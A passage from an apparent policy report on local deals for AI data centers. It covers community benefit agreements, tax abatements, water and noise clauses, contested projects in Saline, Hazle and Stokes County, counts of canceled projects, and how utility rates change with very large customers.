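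Developers can also learn what to offer from the conditions attached to a pause. If Georgia stops construction until it has rules on utility bills and water, companies can lobby for rules they can afford and then comply with them. In the meantime, a developer couldn't avoid the pause by moving to another Georgia county, but might by moving to Alabama.

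## What community agreements, taxes and water promises contain

Developers and local governments have already written terms on money, noise and water into contracts, often after negotiating them in secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026) compares ten of these agreements, some of which the federation could get only through public records requests. Its closing summary still uses the earlier count of eight, from the federation's *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*. *Before Breaking Ground* describes all ten as executed, but St. Louis seemed to be still negotiating parts of its deal, and the document from Warrenton, Missouri, is an analysis of an agreement.

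### What each side gives

Nine of the ten documents cover taxes and eight cover payments or other contributions, but only six cover water use and five cover noise. Seven of the deals illustrate the range of terms.

| Place | Developer gives | Government gives | If the developer defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million to a community fund | 70% property tax rebate for 20 years, worth about $529 million | City can suspend or end the deal, or sue, after 60 days |
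| El Paso, Texas | $800 million investment and 50 jobs | 80% rebate of city property tax, part of incentives worth up to $550 million | City can reduce the rebate or end the deal |
| Festus, Missouri | $40 million over ten years, a $5 million fire station, an offer to buy certain homes within 1,000 feet | Tax on equipment cut by 75% to 100% for 25 years | Meeting, mediation, then court |
| Frederick County, Maryland | Over $110 million for schools, parks and other projects, a 55-decibel noise limit | Zoning frozen during construction | 60 days to fix it, then arbitration before any lawsuit |
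| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million, limits on noise and water | Exemption from new data center zoning | City draws on a bank guarantee or asks a court for an order |
| St. Louis, Missouri | $30 per square foot, almost $16 million | Permission to build, no tax breaks | Fixed damages if hiring or tax revenue falls short |
| Warrenton, Missouri | $45 million to the sheriff, $30 million to emergency services, $4 million to the city | Tax on equipment cut by about 75% for 15 years | Higher payments if jobs fall short |

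Several governments also limited their own power to restrict projects later. In DeKalb, Illinois, later ordinances don't apply to the project unless the developers choose to accept them. In Frederick County, any county action that restricts the project automatically counts as a breach of the agreement. A council that voters elect to stop data centers may therefore be unable to stop those its predecessors agreed to.

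Usually only the government that signed an agreement can enforce it, and some governments accepted very weak terms. Pima County, Arizona, can't ask a court to order the company to keep its promises, and the community spending in its agreement is a projection that the developer can change. The job requirements in El Paso, Warrenton and St. Louis are binding, although the numbers are small. The federation concludes that none of the agreements had binding job requirements, but its own descriptions of these three include penalties for hiring too few people.

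A community doesn't have to enforce a gift that is paid up front. Hoplamazian reports that OpenAI, Oracle and other companies donated $10 million for a recreation center in Saline, Michigan. But the recreation center belongs to the city of Saline, and the data center is in the neighboring township that the developers had sued.

### Why an agreement can't repair zoning

Officials told the federation that an agreement can't fix a gap in zoning. Many zoning codes don't mention data centers, so an official has to decide which existing category fits. If that category is allowed on the land, the developer can build without the council's approval. A contract with one developer doesn't bind the next, who can use the same gap without signing anything. The gap also weakens the town's position in the first negotiation, because the town can't offer a permission the developer already has.

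In February 2025 Lancaster's zoning officer advised developers that data centers were a permitted use on two former printing sites. The developers bought the land and began demolition months before the city agreed terms with them. In July 2026 the council limited future data centers to 16 parcels and required special approval, noise tests and air tests, but it exempted the two projects covered by the agreement, according to a meeting summary by Govly (2026).

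Pennsylvania towns also can't demand money through zoning, according to *Community Benefit Agreement*, a draft by the local campaign group Power the Valley. The group recommends a separate contract in return for the community's support. Lancaster's contract states that it is unrelated to past or future permits. That may help in court, but it is unlikely to convince residents who suspect the city of selling its approval.

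### The Lancaster agreement, clause by clause

Lancaster's council approved its agreement in November 2025, although some residents asked it to delay or reject the deal, according to LancasterOnline's *Lancaster City Council votes to approve data center benefits agreement* (2025). The developers plan three buildings on two campuses, totaling about 2 million square feet. The first tenant is CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. The terms below come from the City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025), an unsigned November draft that matches the city's summary on the main points.

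The owners promise $10 million to a community foundation and $10 million to a city fund for clean energy and sustainability. The payments come in $2.5 million installments, half of them due when financing or construction starts and half when the computers start running. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) adds a separate $250,000 for a total of $20.25 million, but the draft agreement counts that sum toward the first installment, so the total is $20 million. The full amount depends on the two buildings on the east campus. The largest building, on the west campus, triggers no contribution to either fund unless it misses the clean-energy target.

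A six-member committee decides how to spend the foundation's half. The developers hold two seats, and the county's economic development company holds one. That company had joined three other business and civic groups in a letter supporting the deal (Lancaster Chamber (2025)).

The noise each campus sends to nearby homes may not exceed the level in the quietest hour measured there before construction, with separate limits for day and night. Columbia Law School and the Federation of American Scientists both criticize the lack of a decibel limit. This seems a bit unfair, because the measurement itself sets a limit in decibels, which on a quiet street could be stricter than the 60 allowed in Festus. A campus exactly as loud as the existing background would raise the total by 3 decibels, which most people would barely notice. The checks are weaker, because the owners test when they finish building,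 and after that the city can demand a new test only once every two years, following a complaint it considers reasonable.

Each campus may use no more than 20,000 gallons of water a day. The previous user averaged 100,000 to 125,000 gallons, according to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*. This is probably the best clause in the contract, because it sets a number that can be checked with a water meter.

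The power clause is much looser. All electricity must be "derived from clean energy sources", but the owners can comply by buying renewable energy certificates from anywhere in the United States. Each certificate represents clean power generated somewhere, so the data center can still run on whatever the local grid supplies. A ten-year contract counts as full compliance for all 20 years of the agreement.

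An owner can also pay $2.5 million to use just 80% clean power in a building on the east campus. The agreement doesn't give the project's electricity use, but ENR's *Turner-Wohlsen JV Will Build $6B Pennsylvania Data Center for Startup CoreWeave* puts it at about 100 megawatts at first, expandable to 300. If one building used 100 megawatts around the clock, the 20% that wasn't clean would come to 1.75 million megawatt-hours over ten years. The owner would pay about $1.43 per megawatt-hour, so the penalty is more like a cheap alternative to compliance.

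The owners must report to the city council every April, but only on clean energy, not on noise, water use or local hiring. For hiring, they promise "good faith efforts" and a plan with percentage targets, but these promises would be hard to enforce if the owners missed the targets.

An owner that misses a payment has ten business days to make it up before the city can collect from a bank guarantee. It has 30 days to fix any other failure, or 60 if the fix takes longer. After that, the city can ask a court for an order, and the city's summary of the deal lists a shutdown as the strongest remedy. Columbia Law School warns that a small government may lack the staff and money for such a court case.

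Apart from the $250,000, an owner owes nothing until its permits are final and no appeal is pending, so a neighbor who sues over a permit delays the town's money. Middlesex Township's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2026), an unsigned draft from another part of Pennsylvania, ties payment to the end of litigation more explicitly. The developer would pay $14 million in six installments, but its own lawyers would hold the money until every legal challenge to the project was over. Residents who want a new police substation would have a reason to resent the neighbors who went to court.

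In Lancaster, only the city signed the contract on the community's behalf. The contract rules out enforcement by third parties, so a family kept awake by the chillers can't sue under it. Lancaster Stands Up, a community group, said it received a version of the contract only two days before the vote. Residents hadn't promised to stop objecting, and some were still asking for a moratorium in July 2026.

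### Taxes and what towns give back

Local governments tax a data center's land and buildings, and in some states they also tax the equipment inside. The equipment matters more in an AI data center, because the chips cost more than the building and the company replaces them every few years. States usually also charge sales tax on equipment, but many exempt data centers, and a town can't bargain over an exemption that the state has already granted. Ten states each lose more than $100 million a year from these exemptions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Community Benefits from a Hyperscale Data Center Are a Mighty Tall Order*.

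An abatement cuts the tax on a property for a set number of years. With a rebate, the company pays the tax and gets some of the money back. A payment in lieu of taxes is an agreed sum that replaces a tax the company no longer owes. Warrenton combines these ideas. It takes legal ownership of the equipment and leases it back to the company, which removes the ordinary tax, and then charges the company 25% of what most local bodies would have received from that tax. To do this, it will issue $85 billion in bonds, or about $10 million per resident. In deals of this kind, the company normally buys the bonds itself and the city doesn't have to repay them from taxes, though the Federation of American Scientists finds the figure alarming.

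In Cedar Rapids, an abatement changes what the community receives. The federation's upper estimate of property taxes from the project is $1 billion.

| | Without the rebate | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Property tax | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Rebate to the developer | $0 | −$529 million |
| Payments to the community fund | $0 | $18 million |
| Net revenue | $1,000 million | $489 million |

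The fund returns about 3 cents for every dollar of the rebate. The agreement cost the public $511 million if the company would have built there anyway, but the public gained $489 million if the company would have gone elsewhere. The rebate therefore paid off on average only if the chance of getting the data center without the rebate was below about 49%. These figures leave out the city's spending on roads and services, a separate rebate on electricity fees, and the lower value of money that arrives in 20 years.

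Residents may hear about the $18 million fund but not the much larger rebate. In Festus, the community payments depend on the developers receiving their tax abatement. In these places, part of the developer's apparent gift is tax revenue that the government agreed to give up.

Lancaster gave no city tax breaks, but Pennsylvania's property tax doesn't apply to data center equipment. Power the Valley estimates that a 300-megawatt campus there would pay only $2 million to $7 million a year. The group is arguing for larger contract payments, so it has a reason to prefer a low estimate.

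Tax revenue can visibly improve a town. Quincy, Washington, used it to lower residents' property taxes, replace a hospital and upgrade the high school, according to Third Way's *No Free Ride*. But the prospect of revenue may persuade officials more than residents. In Stokes County, North Carolina, a developer promised to add as much as $40 million to the annual tax base. "Do I want a data center? Not so much," said Commissioner Sonya Cox, who voted for it because of what the revenue could do. The county reversed its approval three months later after a public backlash and a lawsuit, Skibell (2026) reports in *The data center boom — and its tax promises — run into rural resistance*.

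### Loudoun County

Loudoun County, Virginia, depends on data centers more visibly than any other American county. It has more than 25 million square feet of them in operation and another 4 million under construction. Virginia lets counties tax the computers in data centers, and by 2025 data centers supplied more than a third of Loudoun's general revenue. The county cut its property tax rate from about $1.30 per $100 of value in 2010 to about $0.80 in 2025. On a $700,000 house, the difference is about $3,500 a year, although rising house prices canceled much of the saving.

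Residents kept fighting noise, new sites and the power lines that serve them. In March 2025 the county's supervisors ended automatic approval for data centers where it still applied, so each new proposal needs a public hearing and a vote. Mike Turner, the board's vice chair, has called community benefits agreements "absolutely the right direction" (GovTech), which suggests that even this county's leaders think taxes alone aren't enough.

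But Loudoun hasn't banned data centers, and a ban that drove out existing ones would leave the county with a huge budget shortfall. The money seems to have made the county government dependent on the industry without making residents content. It's impossible to tell from the zoning votes whether residents would have been angrier without the lower taxes. Loudoun is also a poor guide for a town that gives most of the tax back, or for one in a state that doesn't tax the computers.

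### What the water promises measure

Closed-loop cooling reuses the liquid that carries heat away from the chips. A promise to use it gives little assurance about water use unless the developer also says how the heat leaves the site, because the loop can still pass its heat to a cooling tower that evaporates water.

Lancaster's cap of 20,000 gallons a day effectively rules out evaporative cooling, even if the developer's lawyers can dispute what the clause on closed loops requires. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a 100-megawatt campus that relied entirely on evaporation would need around 950,000 gallons a day. The permitted amount could remove only about 2% of the heat.

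Saving water usually takes more electricity, because chillers and fans replace evaporation. A 10% increase in demand at a 100-megawatt site would be 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 homes. Some power plants also evaporate water, so generating the extra electricity may offset part of the saving. A promise that satisfies neighbors worried about their wells can therefore add to the electricity demand that worries ratepayers. St. Louis addresses both concerns by requiring air-cooled chillers and limiting a site's total electricity use to 1.25 times what its computers use.

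Data centers can replace drinking water with reclaimed water, which is wastewater that a utility has treated for reuse, but they may still use a lot of water. In Frederick County, a planned system would cut the developer's maximum allocation of drinking water from 1.5 million gallons a day to 0.3 million, while supplying up to 5.3 million gallons of reclaimed water for cooling. This would better protect the town's drinking water supply, but the water that evaporates during cooling would not return to the river.

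"Replenishment" means paying for projects that save or restore water elsewhere, such as repairing a utility's leaking pipes or restoring a wetland. In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), Microsoft promises to restore more water than it withdraws, in the same water district. But a yearly total can balance even if the data center draws heavily on wells during a dry August and the wetland fills in March.

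Microsoft also aims to improve "water-use intensity" by 40% by 2030. Intensity is water use per unit of activity, so Microsoft could meet this target and still use 20% more water if its data centers did twice as much work.

Residents can't check these promises without figures for the local site. In 2021 The Dalles, Oregon, agreed to supply Google with an undisclosed amount of groundwater and sued to keep the company's water use private, according to *The Dalles approves controversial water deal with Google* (Parks, 2021). The city dropped the case the following year, and the records showed that Google was using more than a quarter of the city's water. Microsoft promises to publish water use for each data center region, which is better than a national total but may not show how much a town's local data center uses.

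### Company-wide plans

In the plan it announced in January 2026, Microsoft promises not only the water measures but also to cover its data centers' electricity costs, train local workers, add to the local tax base, and fund AI training and nonprofits. It also promises to set up community advisory boards at major sites and pay full local property taxes without asking municipalities for breaks (GeekWire). The tax promise would rule out a municipal rebate like the one in Cedar Rapids, but it doesn't cover state sales-tax exemptions. The plan applies only to data centers that Microsoft builds, owns and operates, not to capacity it rents from other companies.

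Within days, OpenAI promised a tailored plan for each Stargate site, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises AI data centers won't raise local electricity prices*. In August it made more specific promises for a site in Pike County, Ohio, where it plans to rent about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. OpenAI (2026) pledged $40 million for community grants, in addition to $40 million from the developer, SB Energy. It also promised air-cooled closed loops and annual reports on water, energy, hiring and community spending. The company counts more than $160 million in benefits for Pike County and Ohio, but about half of that is credit for college students across the state to use its own coding tool.

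OpenAI extended its promises nationally on November 5, two days after the midterm elections, but said it had been working on them before the vote (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*). It will publish construction plans and noise forecasts before building, name a local contact, and mostly stop using nondisclosure agreements with officials, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI给数据中心立规矩* (2026). Google and Anthropic have also made promises about electricity costs.

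EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) describes the electricity commitment as covering future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates. SB Energy will own and operate the Pike County site, so residents there have to rely on the separate promises made in August.

None of these company announcements gives a town the rights it would have under a contract. Contracts also contain plenty of loose language, so it is more useful to distinguish commitments by whether someone can identify a breach and act on it.

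| Promise | Where it appears | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 20,000 gallons a day per campus, Lancaster | Contract | The city, in court |
| Annual independent noise report, St. Louis | Building permission | The city, through the permit |
| $14 million, Middlesex Township | Draft contract, binding on later owners of the land | The township, once both sides sign |
| "Reasonable efforts" to use 50% renewable energy, St. Louis | Contract terms | The city in theory, but missing the target carries no real penalty |
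| Restore more water than Microsoft withdraws | Company plan | Nobody in the town |
| Local hiring and community spending, Pike County | Company statement, with a "Community Compact" to follow | Depends on what the compact contains |

A town can make a company's promise enforceable by copying it into a contract or permit. If the company refuses to sign, it shows residents that it is unwilling to be bound by its own public promise. The AI Now Institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* prefers legislation, which would also protect towns that negotiate badly or never get an offer. OpenAI has asked lawmakers to require all developers to keep some of the promises it has made, including paying for electricity and limiting nondisclosure agreements. Its competitors would then bear the same costs.

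## What happened to contested projects after concessions

Opponents of a data center rarely sign the agreement that addresses their complaints, so they can still sue, campaign against the officials who signed it, or keep attending meetings. In Saline Township, Michigan, some opponents were still fighting parts of the project ten months after the township settled.

### Saline Township

On September 10, 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted 4–1 against rezoning farmland for a data center that the developer Related Digital planned for Oracle and OpenAI. Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later. Michigan doesn't let a local government completely ban a lawful land use for which there is a demonstrated need, and the township had no industrial areas. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that the board agreed to settle about three weeks after its refusal and that the parties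 filed the deal in court on October 15.

Related Digital had offered $9 million: $2 million to preserve farmland, $2 million for community projects and $5 million for the fire department. The board wanted $4 million for farmland and $8 million for fire services, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. It got both, raising the total to $14 million, or about $6,100 for each of the township's 2,277 residents. The settlement also limited noise to 55 decibels and ruled out water for cooling, and the developer agreed to fix neighbors' wells if the data center made them run dry.

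These terms covered many of the neighbors' compensable grievances, but the board gave in mainly because of the risks of refusing to settle. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, called the settlement "the lesser of two evils". He also said that nobody should read the vote as support for the data center, according to WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025). Lawyers had warned of damages and mentioned a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community. Lucas also feared that the developer might bring in a public institution as a partner, which would leave the township with a data center, no taxes and no control over the site, The Sun Times News reported. The case therefore can't show what $14 million would have bought without a lawsuit. Tim Bruneau, a resident, thought the township should have asked for far more or refused to settle. He was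 probably right that the developer could have paid more, since it agreed to both increases.

Kathryn Haushalter, who owns land nearby, tried to join the case, arguing that the township had not voted in public to settle. A judge turned her down in February 2026. By then the developers had paid the utility DTE a nonrefundable $40 million deposit and ordered $2 billion of equipment, according to Planet Detroit. Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026) reported that by late April they had secured financing and major construction was under way.

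The settlement also required the township to approve a tax break. Oracle asked for a 50% cut in its property taxes for 12 years, based on a $43 billion valuation. In July the board granted the break on only $4.8 billion, a figure from the settlement, which would have left the township with more revenue than Oracle's request, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026). The township's attorney then warned that the cap violated the settlement, and the board voted 5–0 to remove it, Planet Detroit (2026) reported.

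Haushalter and the attorney Ellis Boal asked the state tax commission in August to reject the tax break. They argued that the township had never held the public hearing legally required before creating a special tax district. The township had scheduled the hearing for the September 2025 evening when the board refused the rezoning, then dropped it because the project no longer seemed to be going ahead. Boal said it was too late to hold the hearing now, because construction had started in February and a company must apply within six months of starting, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026). Rejecting the tax break would cost Oracle money but wouldn't stop the data center, which is due to open in 2027.

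### Hazle Township

NorthPoint Development wants to build 15 data center buildings on about 1,280 acres in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, in a project linked to Amazon. The township's supervisors unanimously rejected the project in November 2025 at a meeting attended by more than 200 residents, according to *Hazle Township, PA Unanimously Rejects Data Center Campus* (2025) by Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against data centers. NorthPoint appealed, and over the next seven months it kept improving its offer.

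In February it promised to cool the buildings with treated wastewater and to pay for the pipeline and the upgrades to the treatment plant, WVIA (2026) reported. In May it offered a $30 million fund, partly to offset increases in residents' utility bills, according to The Dallas Post. In June it raised the package to $165 million. Times Leader's *The proposal includes $10,000 grants to every eligible household* gives the breakdown:

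| Part of the package | Amount | When NorthPoint would pay |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 for each of about 4,500 households | $45 million | Once the first building gets its occupancy certificate |
| Township budget, for example a police force or lower trash fees | $105 million | $7 million a year for 15 years |
| Grants for training, arts, recreation and youth programs | $15 million | No date given |

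The offer had grown more than fivefold in about a month. A household that the May offer had not persuaded stood to gain $10,000 under the June offer, so it had some reason to wait and see whether the amount would rise again. Households would not receive the money until NorthPoint had finished a building.

One opponent called the package "bribery" on a local campaign's Facebook page. Many residents said much the same, according to TechSpot's *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000* (2026). Some were interested in the money, but many others thought it was far too little to make up for a fall in house prices. A 5% fall would cost the owner of a $200,000 house $10,000, the entire payment. These people object to the amount, so NorthPoint might still win them over with a larger payment or a guaranteed sale price.

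Ed Parks, who lives next to the site in the Eagle Rock resort community, accused NorthPoint of trying "to drive a wedge" between close neighbors and people a couple of miles away. Equal payments do favor the people farther away, who get the same $10,000 for putting up with much less. Audacy's *Hazle Township pauses data center approvals to rewrite zoning rules* describes a county judge's May 2026 ruling that the project must go before the township's zoning hearing board. In Pennsylvania such a board is supposed to apply the criteria in the zoning ordinance, however popular the project is, so NorthPoint can't get the data center approved by paying for the support of a majority of households. Neighbors who are still unhappy can testify against it and appeal.

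The supervisors also voted in June to spend 180 days rewriting their zoning rules, a period due to end in early December. They were looking at a county model that recommends at least 2,000 feet between the largest data centers and homes. NorthPoint had told residents that its closest building would be more than 1,500 feet from the nearest house. The new rules may not apply to an application NorthPoint had already filed, but if they do, the company may have to redesign the site.

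The dispute was still unresolved at the end of September. The supervisors had rejected the project seven months before the $10,000 offer, so the offer can't have caused the rejection. The offer hasn't visibly reversed that decision either, although no poll compares residents' views before and after the letter arrived.

### Stokes County and Tucson

Commissioners in Stokes County, North Carolina, approved a data center called Project Delta in January 2026, against the advice of their own planning board. The developer had promised $40 million for the "annual tax base". If that means yearly revenue, it is nearly $900 for each of the county's about 45,000 residents. The county's median income is around $46,000. One resident, Elijah Evans, asked the commissioners how much money it would take for them to "sell the soul of this county".

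Residents sued, and some challenged commissioners in the primaries. Skibell reports that the opponents included landowners, environmental groups, Native American groups, and descendants of both enslaved people and plantation owners. Most of the complaints concerned noise, wells and energy prices, which a developer could address. But the site once held villages of the Saura tribe and slave plantations, and a quieter cooling system would not satisfy someone who objects to any building there. People in the area had also fought off timber mills, gas drillers and coal ash dumps before, so they knew how to organize.

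The commissioners withdrew their approval in April and restarted the permitting process, which delayed the project until at least mid-July, when they could consider it again.

Beale Infrastructure redesigned its Project Blue data center after Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site. Beale had sought annexation so that the data center could use the city's reclaimed water, and had offered to build a pipeline to carry it. The city council voted unanimously against annexation in August 2025. The site was in Pima County, outside the city limits, so Beale kept it and switched to air cooling, which uses much less water. Opponents then fought the project's power contract, which state regulators approved in December 2025.

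The redesign was a real concession, which the city's residents won by opposing the project. But it probably raised the site's electricity demand, and the same coalition took up a new issue.

### Officials who approve

The town or its residents receive the concession, while the officials who vote for it bear the political consequences. In Festus, Missouri, the council approved its $40 million agreement, and days later, in April 2026, voters removed the council members who were up for election. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, where the developer Vantage is building a campus for Oracle and OpenAI, voters chose the same month to require their approval before the city creates large tax-financing districts. That requirement makes the next such deal harder but doesn't undo the approval of the campus.

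Similar turnover has followed data center proposals in northeastern Pennsylvania. Archbald, a borough with six proposed campuses, replaced nearly its entire council in less than a year, according to WVIA's *Supervisor resigns in Clinton Twp. as residents question ties to data center* (2026). In nearby Clifton Township, a longtime supervisor lost to a candidate more skeptical of a large project there.

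Recalls have been much less effective. *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights* (Figueroa Nogueira, 2026) reports that at least 28 officials in eight Michigan communities faced recall efforts over data centers, but apparently only one effort reached the November ballot. Most of the others failed because of problems with signatures or petition wording. The one that reached the ballot targeted Elaine Ferris, who had served on the Mason City Council for 18 years. She said she voted for regulations to protect the city before any developer arrived. An official who sees a colleague face recall for regulating data centers may well decide that no offer is worth the risk of approving one.

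Some local bodies still approve data centers. In October 2026, the planning commission of Van Buren Township, near the Detroit airport, approved the site plan for a 1-gigawatt Google data center. The approval was the last major permit the project needed, according to House (2026), *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center*. That summer, the council in Wixom, another Detroit suburb, had unanimously refused to lift its moratorium.

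### Nine cases compared

| Project | Main objections | Concession | What opponents did next | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saline Township, Michigan | Farmland, water, bills | $14 million and design limits, October 2025 | Tried to join the lawsuit, contested the tax break | Under construction, due in 2027 |
| Hazle Township, Pennsylvania | Noise, house prices, water | $165 million package, June 2026 | Called the money a bribe and kept objecting | No approval, still in dispute in late September 2026 |
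| Stokes County, North Carolina | Noise, wells, historic land | Up to $40 million a year in promised taxes | Sued, ran against commissioners | Approval withdrawn in April 2026, process restarted |
| Project Blue, Arizona | Water, then electricity | Air cooling, after the August 2025 refusal | Fought the power contract | Power contract approved in December 2025 |
| DeForest, Wisconsin | Farmland, water, power lines | $50 million in commitments | Campaigned against annexation | Developer withdrew in early 2026 |
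| Festus, Missouri | Closeness to homes, secrecy | $40 million over ten years | Voted out council members | Approved in spring 2026 |
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | Noise, power, rushed process | $20 million and design limits, November 2025 | Asked for a moratorium | Exempt from the city's July 2026 restrictions |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Noise, bills, secrecy | Developer pays for power equipment, 2025 | Proposed rules for later projects and lost | Under construction |
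| Project Tango, Florida | Closeness to homes | A screen of pines, palms and shrubs | Kept objecting | Failed by September 2026 |

Opponents in all nine places carried on after the concession. The results seem to depend more on what opponents could block than on the size of the offer. DeForest's developer needed the village to annex its land, and the village wouldn't. Lancaster's developers already had zoning permission, and Saline's could sue for it. The Hazle package is nearly twelve times as large as Saline's, but NorthPoint still has no approval there.

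Nine cases are too few to prove this, and they aren't typical. Reporters write about fights, so a county that approves a data center after one quiet meeting seldom makes the news. Developers also make their biggest offers where they expect to lose, as wind companies seem to do. Meta paid for $50,000 teacher bonuses in Richland Parish, Louisiana, where it is building one of the country's largest AI campuses. The bonuses may have kept residents on Meta's side, or residents may have already liked the project.

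### Counting blocked projects

Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI firm 10a Labs, publishes one of the two best-known national counts. It includes both projects that local opposition blocked and projects that were only delayed. Its first report, covering May 2024 to March 2025, counted $64 billion in projects, with $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. Its figure of 75 projects for early 2026 also combines the two categories.

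Heatmap Pro, the research service of the news site Heatmap, counts only cancellations that followed local opposition. It found at least 25 in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024. The canceled projects would have needed at least 4.7 gigawatts. Opposition may not have caused every one of these cancellations, since developers also cancel projects when they lose tenants, financing or a place in the queue for power.

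Both counts can be right because they measure different things. Saline Township's refusal, which lasted 35 days from the vote to the court filing, could be counted as a delay but not as a cancellation.

Dollar totals are even less reliable. Reports valued the Saline project at $7 billion in February 2026, but Oracle valued it at $43 billion in July, probably because the later figure included the computers. The choice of estimate can therefore change a single project's contribution to a total sixfold. Developers can also announce very large sums for speculative projects with no tenant.

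Neither organization separates projects by whether the developer offered a concession. A useful count would record what each developer had offered before the first vote, and it would include projects that nobody fought. The largest offers in Hazle and Saline came after a refusal, so a count that ignored timing would link generous offers with hostile towns.

Heatmap Pro has some of the data needed for such a count. Its review of 2025 found organized opposition to 99 of about 770 planned data centers, and it estimated that around 40% of projects facing sustained opposition are eventually canceled. If that rate applied to all 99, opposition would stop about 40 projects, or 5% of the total. That share has probably risen, because opposition groups multiplied in 2026. Most accounts of the backlash leave out the roughly 670 projects for which the review found no organized opposition.

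### Where refused projects went

No one has published a count of how many developers relocate after a refusal, so the evidence comes from individual projects. Project Blue hardly moved, because the city had refused to annex the land but couldn't stop the county from hosting a data center.

Microsoft withdrew a plan for a data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the area. Three months later Mount Pleasant, the village next door, approved plans for 15 more Microsoft data centers. Microsoft already had a campus there and might have expanded it anyway. But it still had room to build in Racine County after withdrawing from Caledonia.

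Companies often have spare land as well. When Related Digital settled its lawsuit, it owned 476 acres in Bridgewater Township, next to Saline Township. It promised in writing not to develop that land, a valuable concession for Bridgewater.

Some politicians are trying to make willing hosts easier to find. Maryland's energy office told counties to draw up "wish lists" for data center developers, Hoplamazian reports, and Vivek Ramaswamy, a candidate for governor of Ohio, proposed free electricity for towns that accept a data center. Moratoria make willing hosts harder to find, and at least 29 North Carolina counties and municipalities had passed one by July 2026. A developer refused in Stokes County still had many other places to try, but fewer than a year earlier.

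Moving also delays a project. The developer may need a new grid connection, new studies and another round of permits, and power at the second site may arrive a year or two later. Counting a relocated project as no loss would therefore understate what opponents achieved.

### What the losses mean for AI computing

Heatmap Pro counted 4.7 gigawatts of projects canceled in 2025, equal to 16% to 24% of the 20 to 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI projected for AI sites by late 2027. That share is close to an upper limit on the effect of the cancellations, because some of the projects weren't for AI, some would have opened after 2027 or never, and others have moved. The Saline site, at about 1.4 gigawatts, and Google's Van Buren site would together use half as much power as all the canceled projects.

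Even a large permanent loss causes only a short delay when computing grows quickly. Suppose refusals leave a share *s* of the computing that companies would otherwise have had, and computing grows by a factor of *g* each year. The delay in years before companies reach the level they would have had is

*t* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*)

The table uses Epoch AI's figure of fivefold yearly growth in computing for frontier training. Total computing capacity grows more slowly, so the table also gives the delay if computing only doubles each year.

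| Computing lost | Delay at fivefold growth | Delay if computing doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 days | 27 days |
| 20% | 7 weeks | 17 weeks |
| 50% | 5 months | 1 year |

Losing a fifth of all computing would therefore set frontier training back by less than two months at the recent pace, and a single town's refusal would have almost no effect.

The formula assumes that growth afterwards continues at the old rate. Refusals would delay companies much more if they lowered that rate. If computing grew fourfold a year instead of fivefold, companies would be about six months behind after three years and nearly a year behind after six, and the gap would keep widening. To slow growth this way, opponents would have to keep taking away sites faster than developers found new ones. A wave of statewide bans might do that, but local fights probably wouldn't.

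A company that is refused a site can still train its model at another campus, rent computing from someone else, or run fewer services for customers while it finishes training. The refusal reduces its computing only if buildings with power are scarcer than chips, which they sometimes are. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his company could end up with chips in inventory that it had nowhere to plug in. In that situation, a refused or delayed data center leaves some chips idle, but the company will probably cut its less valuable uses of computing before it cuts the training of its next model.

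## Electricity tariffs for very large customers

A town can bargain with a developer over noise and water, but it can't do much about electricity bills, because a state commission sets the utility's rates for a whole region. Commissions have responded to complaints about bills with large-load tariffs, and in March 2026 the White House got seven technology companies to sign a pledge on the same subject. Ratepayers ought to be the easiest group to satisfy, since they mainly stand to lose money.

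### How one customer changes everyone else's bill

A regulated utility's rates are based on the total it needs to collect in a year. This total covers running costs, taxes, a yearly share of what the utility spent on plants and lines, and a return for investors on the part of that spending it hasn't yet recovered (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Headlines*). The state commission approves the total, divides it among classes of customers, such as households and factories, and sets charges that should bring in each class's share.

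Much of a utility's cost is fixed because it has to build for the busiest hours of the year and pay for that equipment even when half of it stands idle. Suppose a utility needs $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, for an average price of $100 per megawatt-hour. A new data center then buys another 2 million. If existing equipment can serve most of that demand and costs rise by only $100 million, the average price falls to about $92. If the utility has to build new plants and costs rise by $300 million, the average price rises to about $108. Even then, other customers would be no worse off if the data center paid the whole $300 million, so the effect on them depends on how the commission splits the cost.

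Data centers use electricity steadily, with average demand at 80% to 90% of their peak, compared with 30% to 40% for households. This spreads the cost of each megawatt of equipment over more electricity sales. Bertolacini and colleagues cite research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that growth in a state's demand tended to lower average prices between 2019 and 2024. That may change as utilities run out of spare capacity, because new equipment often costs more than the old equipment.

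Customers also don't get the savings until the commission lowers the rates. In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, the consultant Burgess (2026) argues that some utilities combine older, lower sales figures with current costs, which keeps rates higher than they should be.

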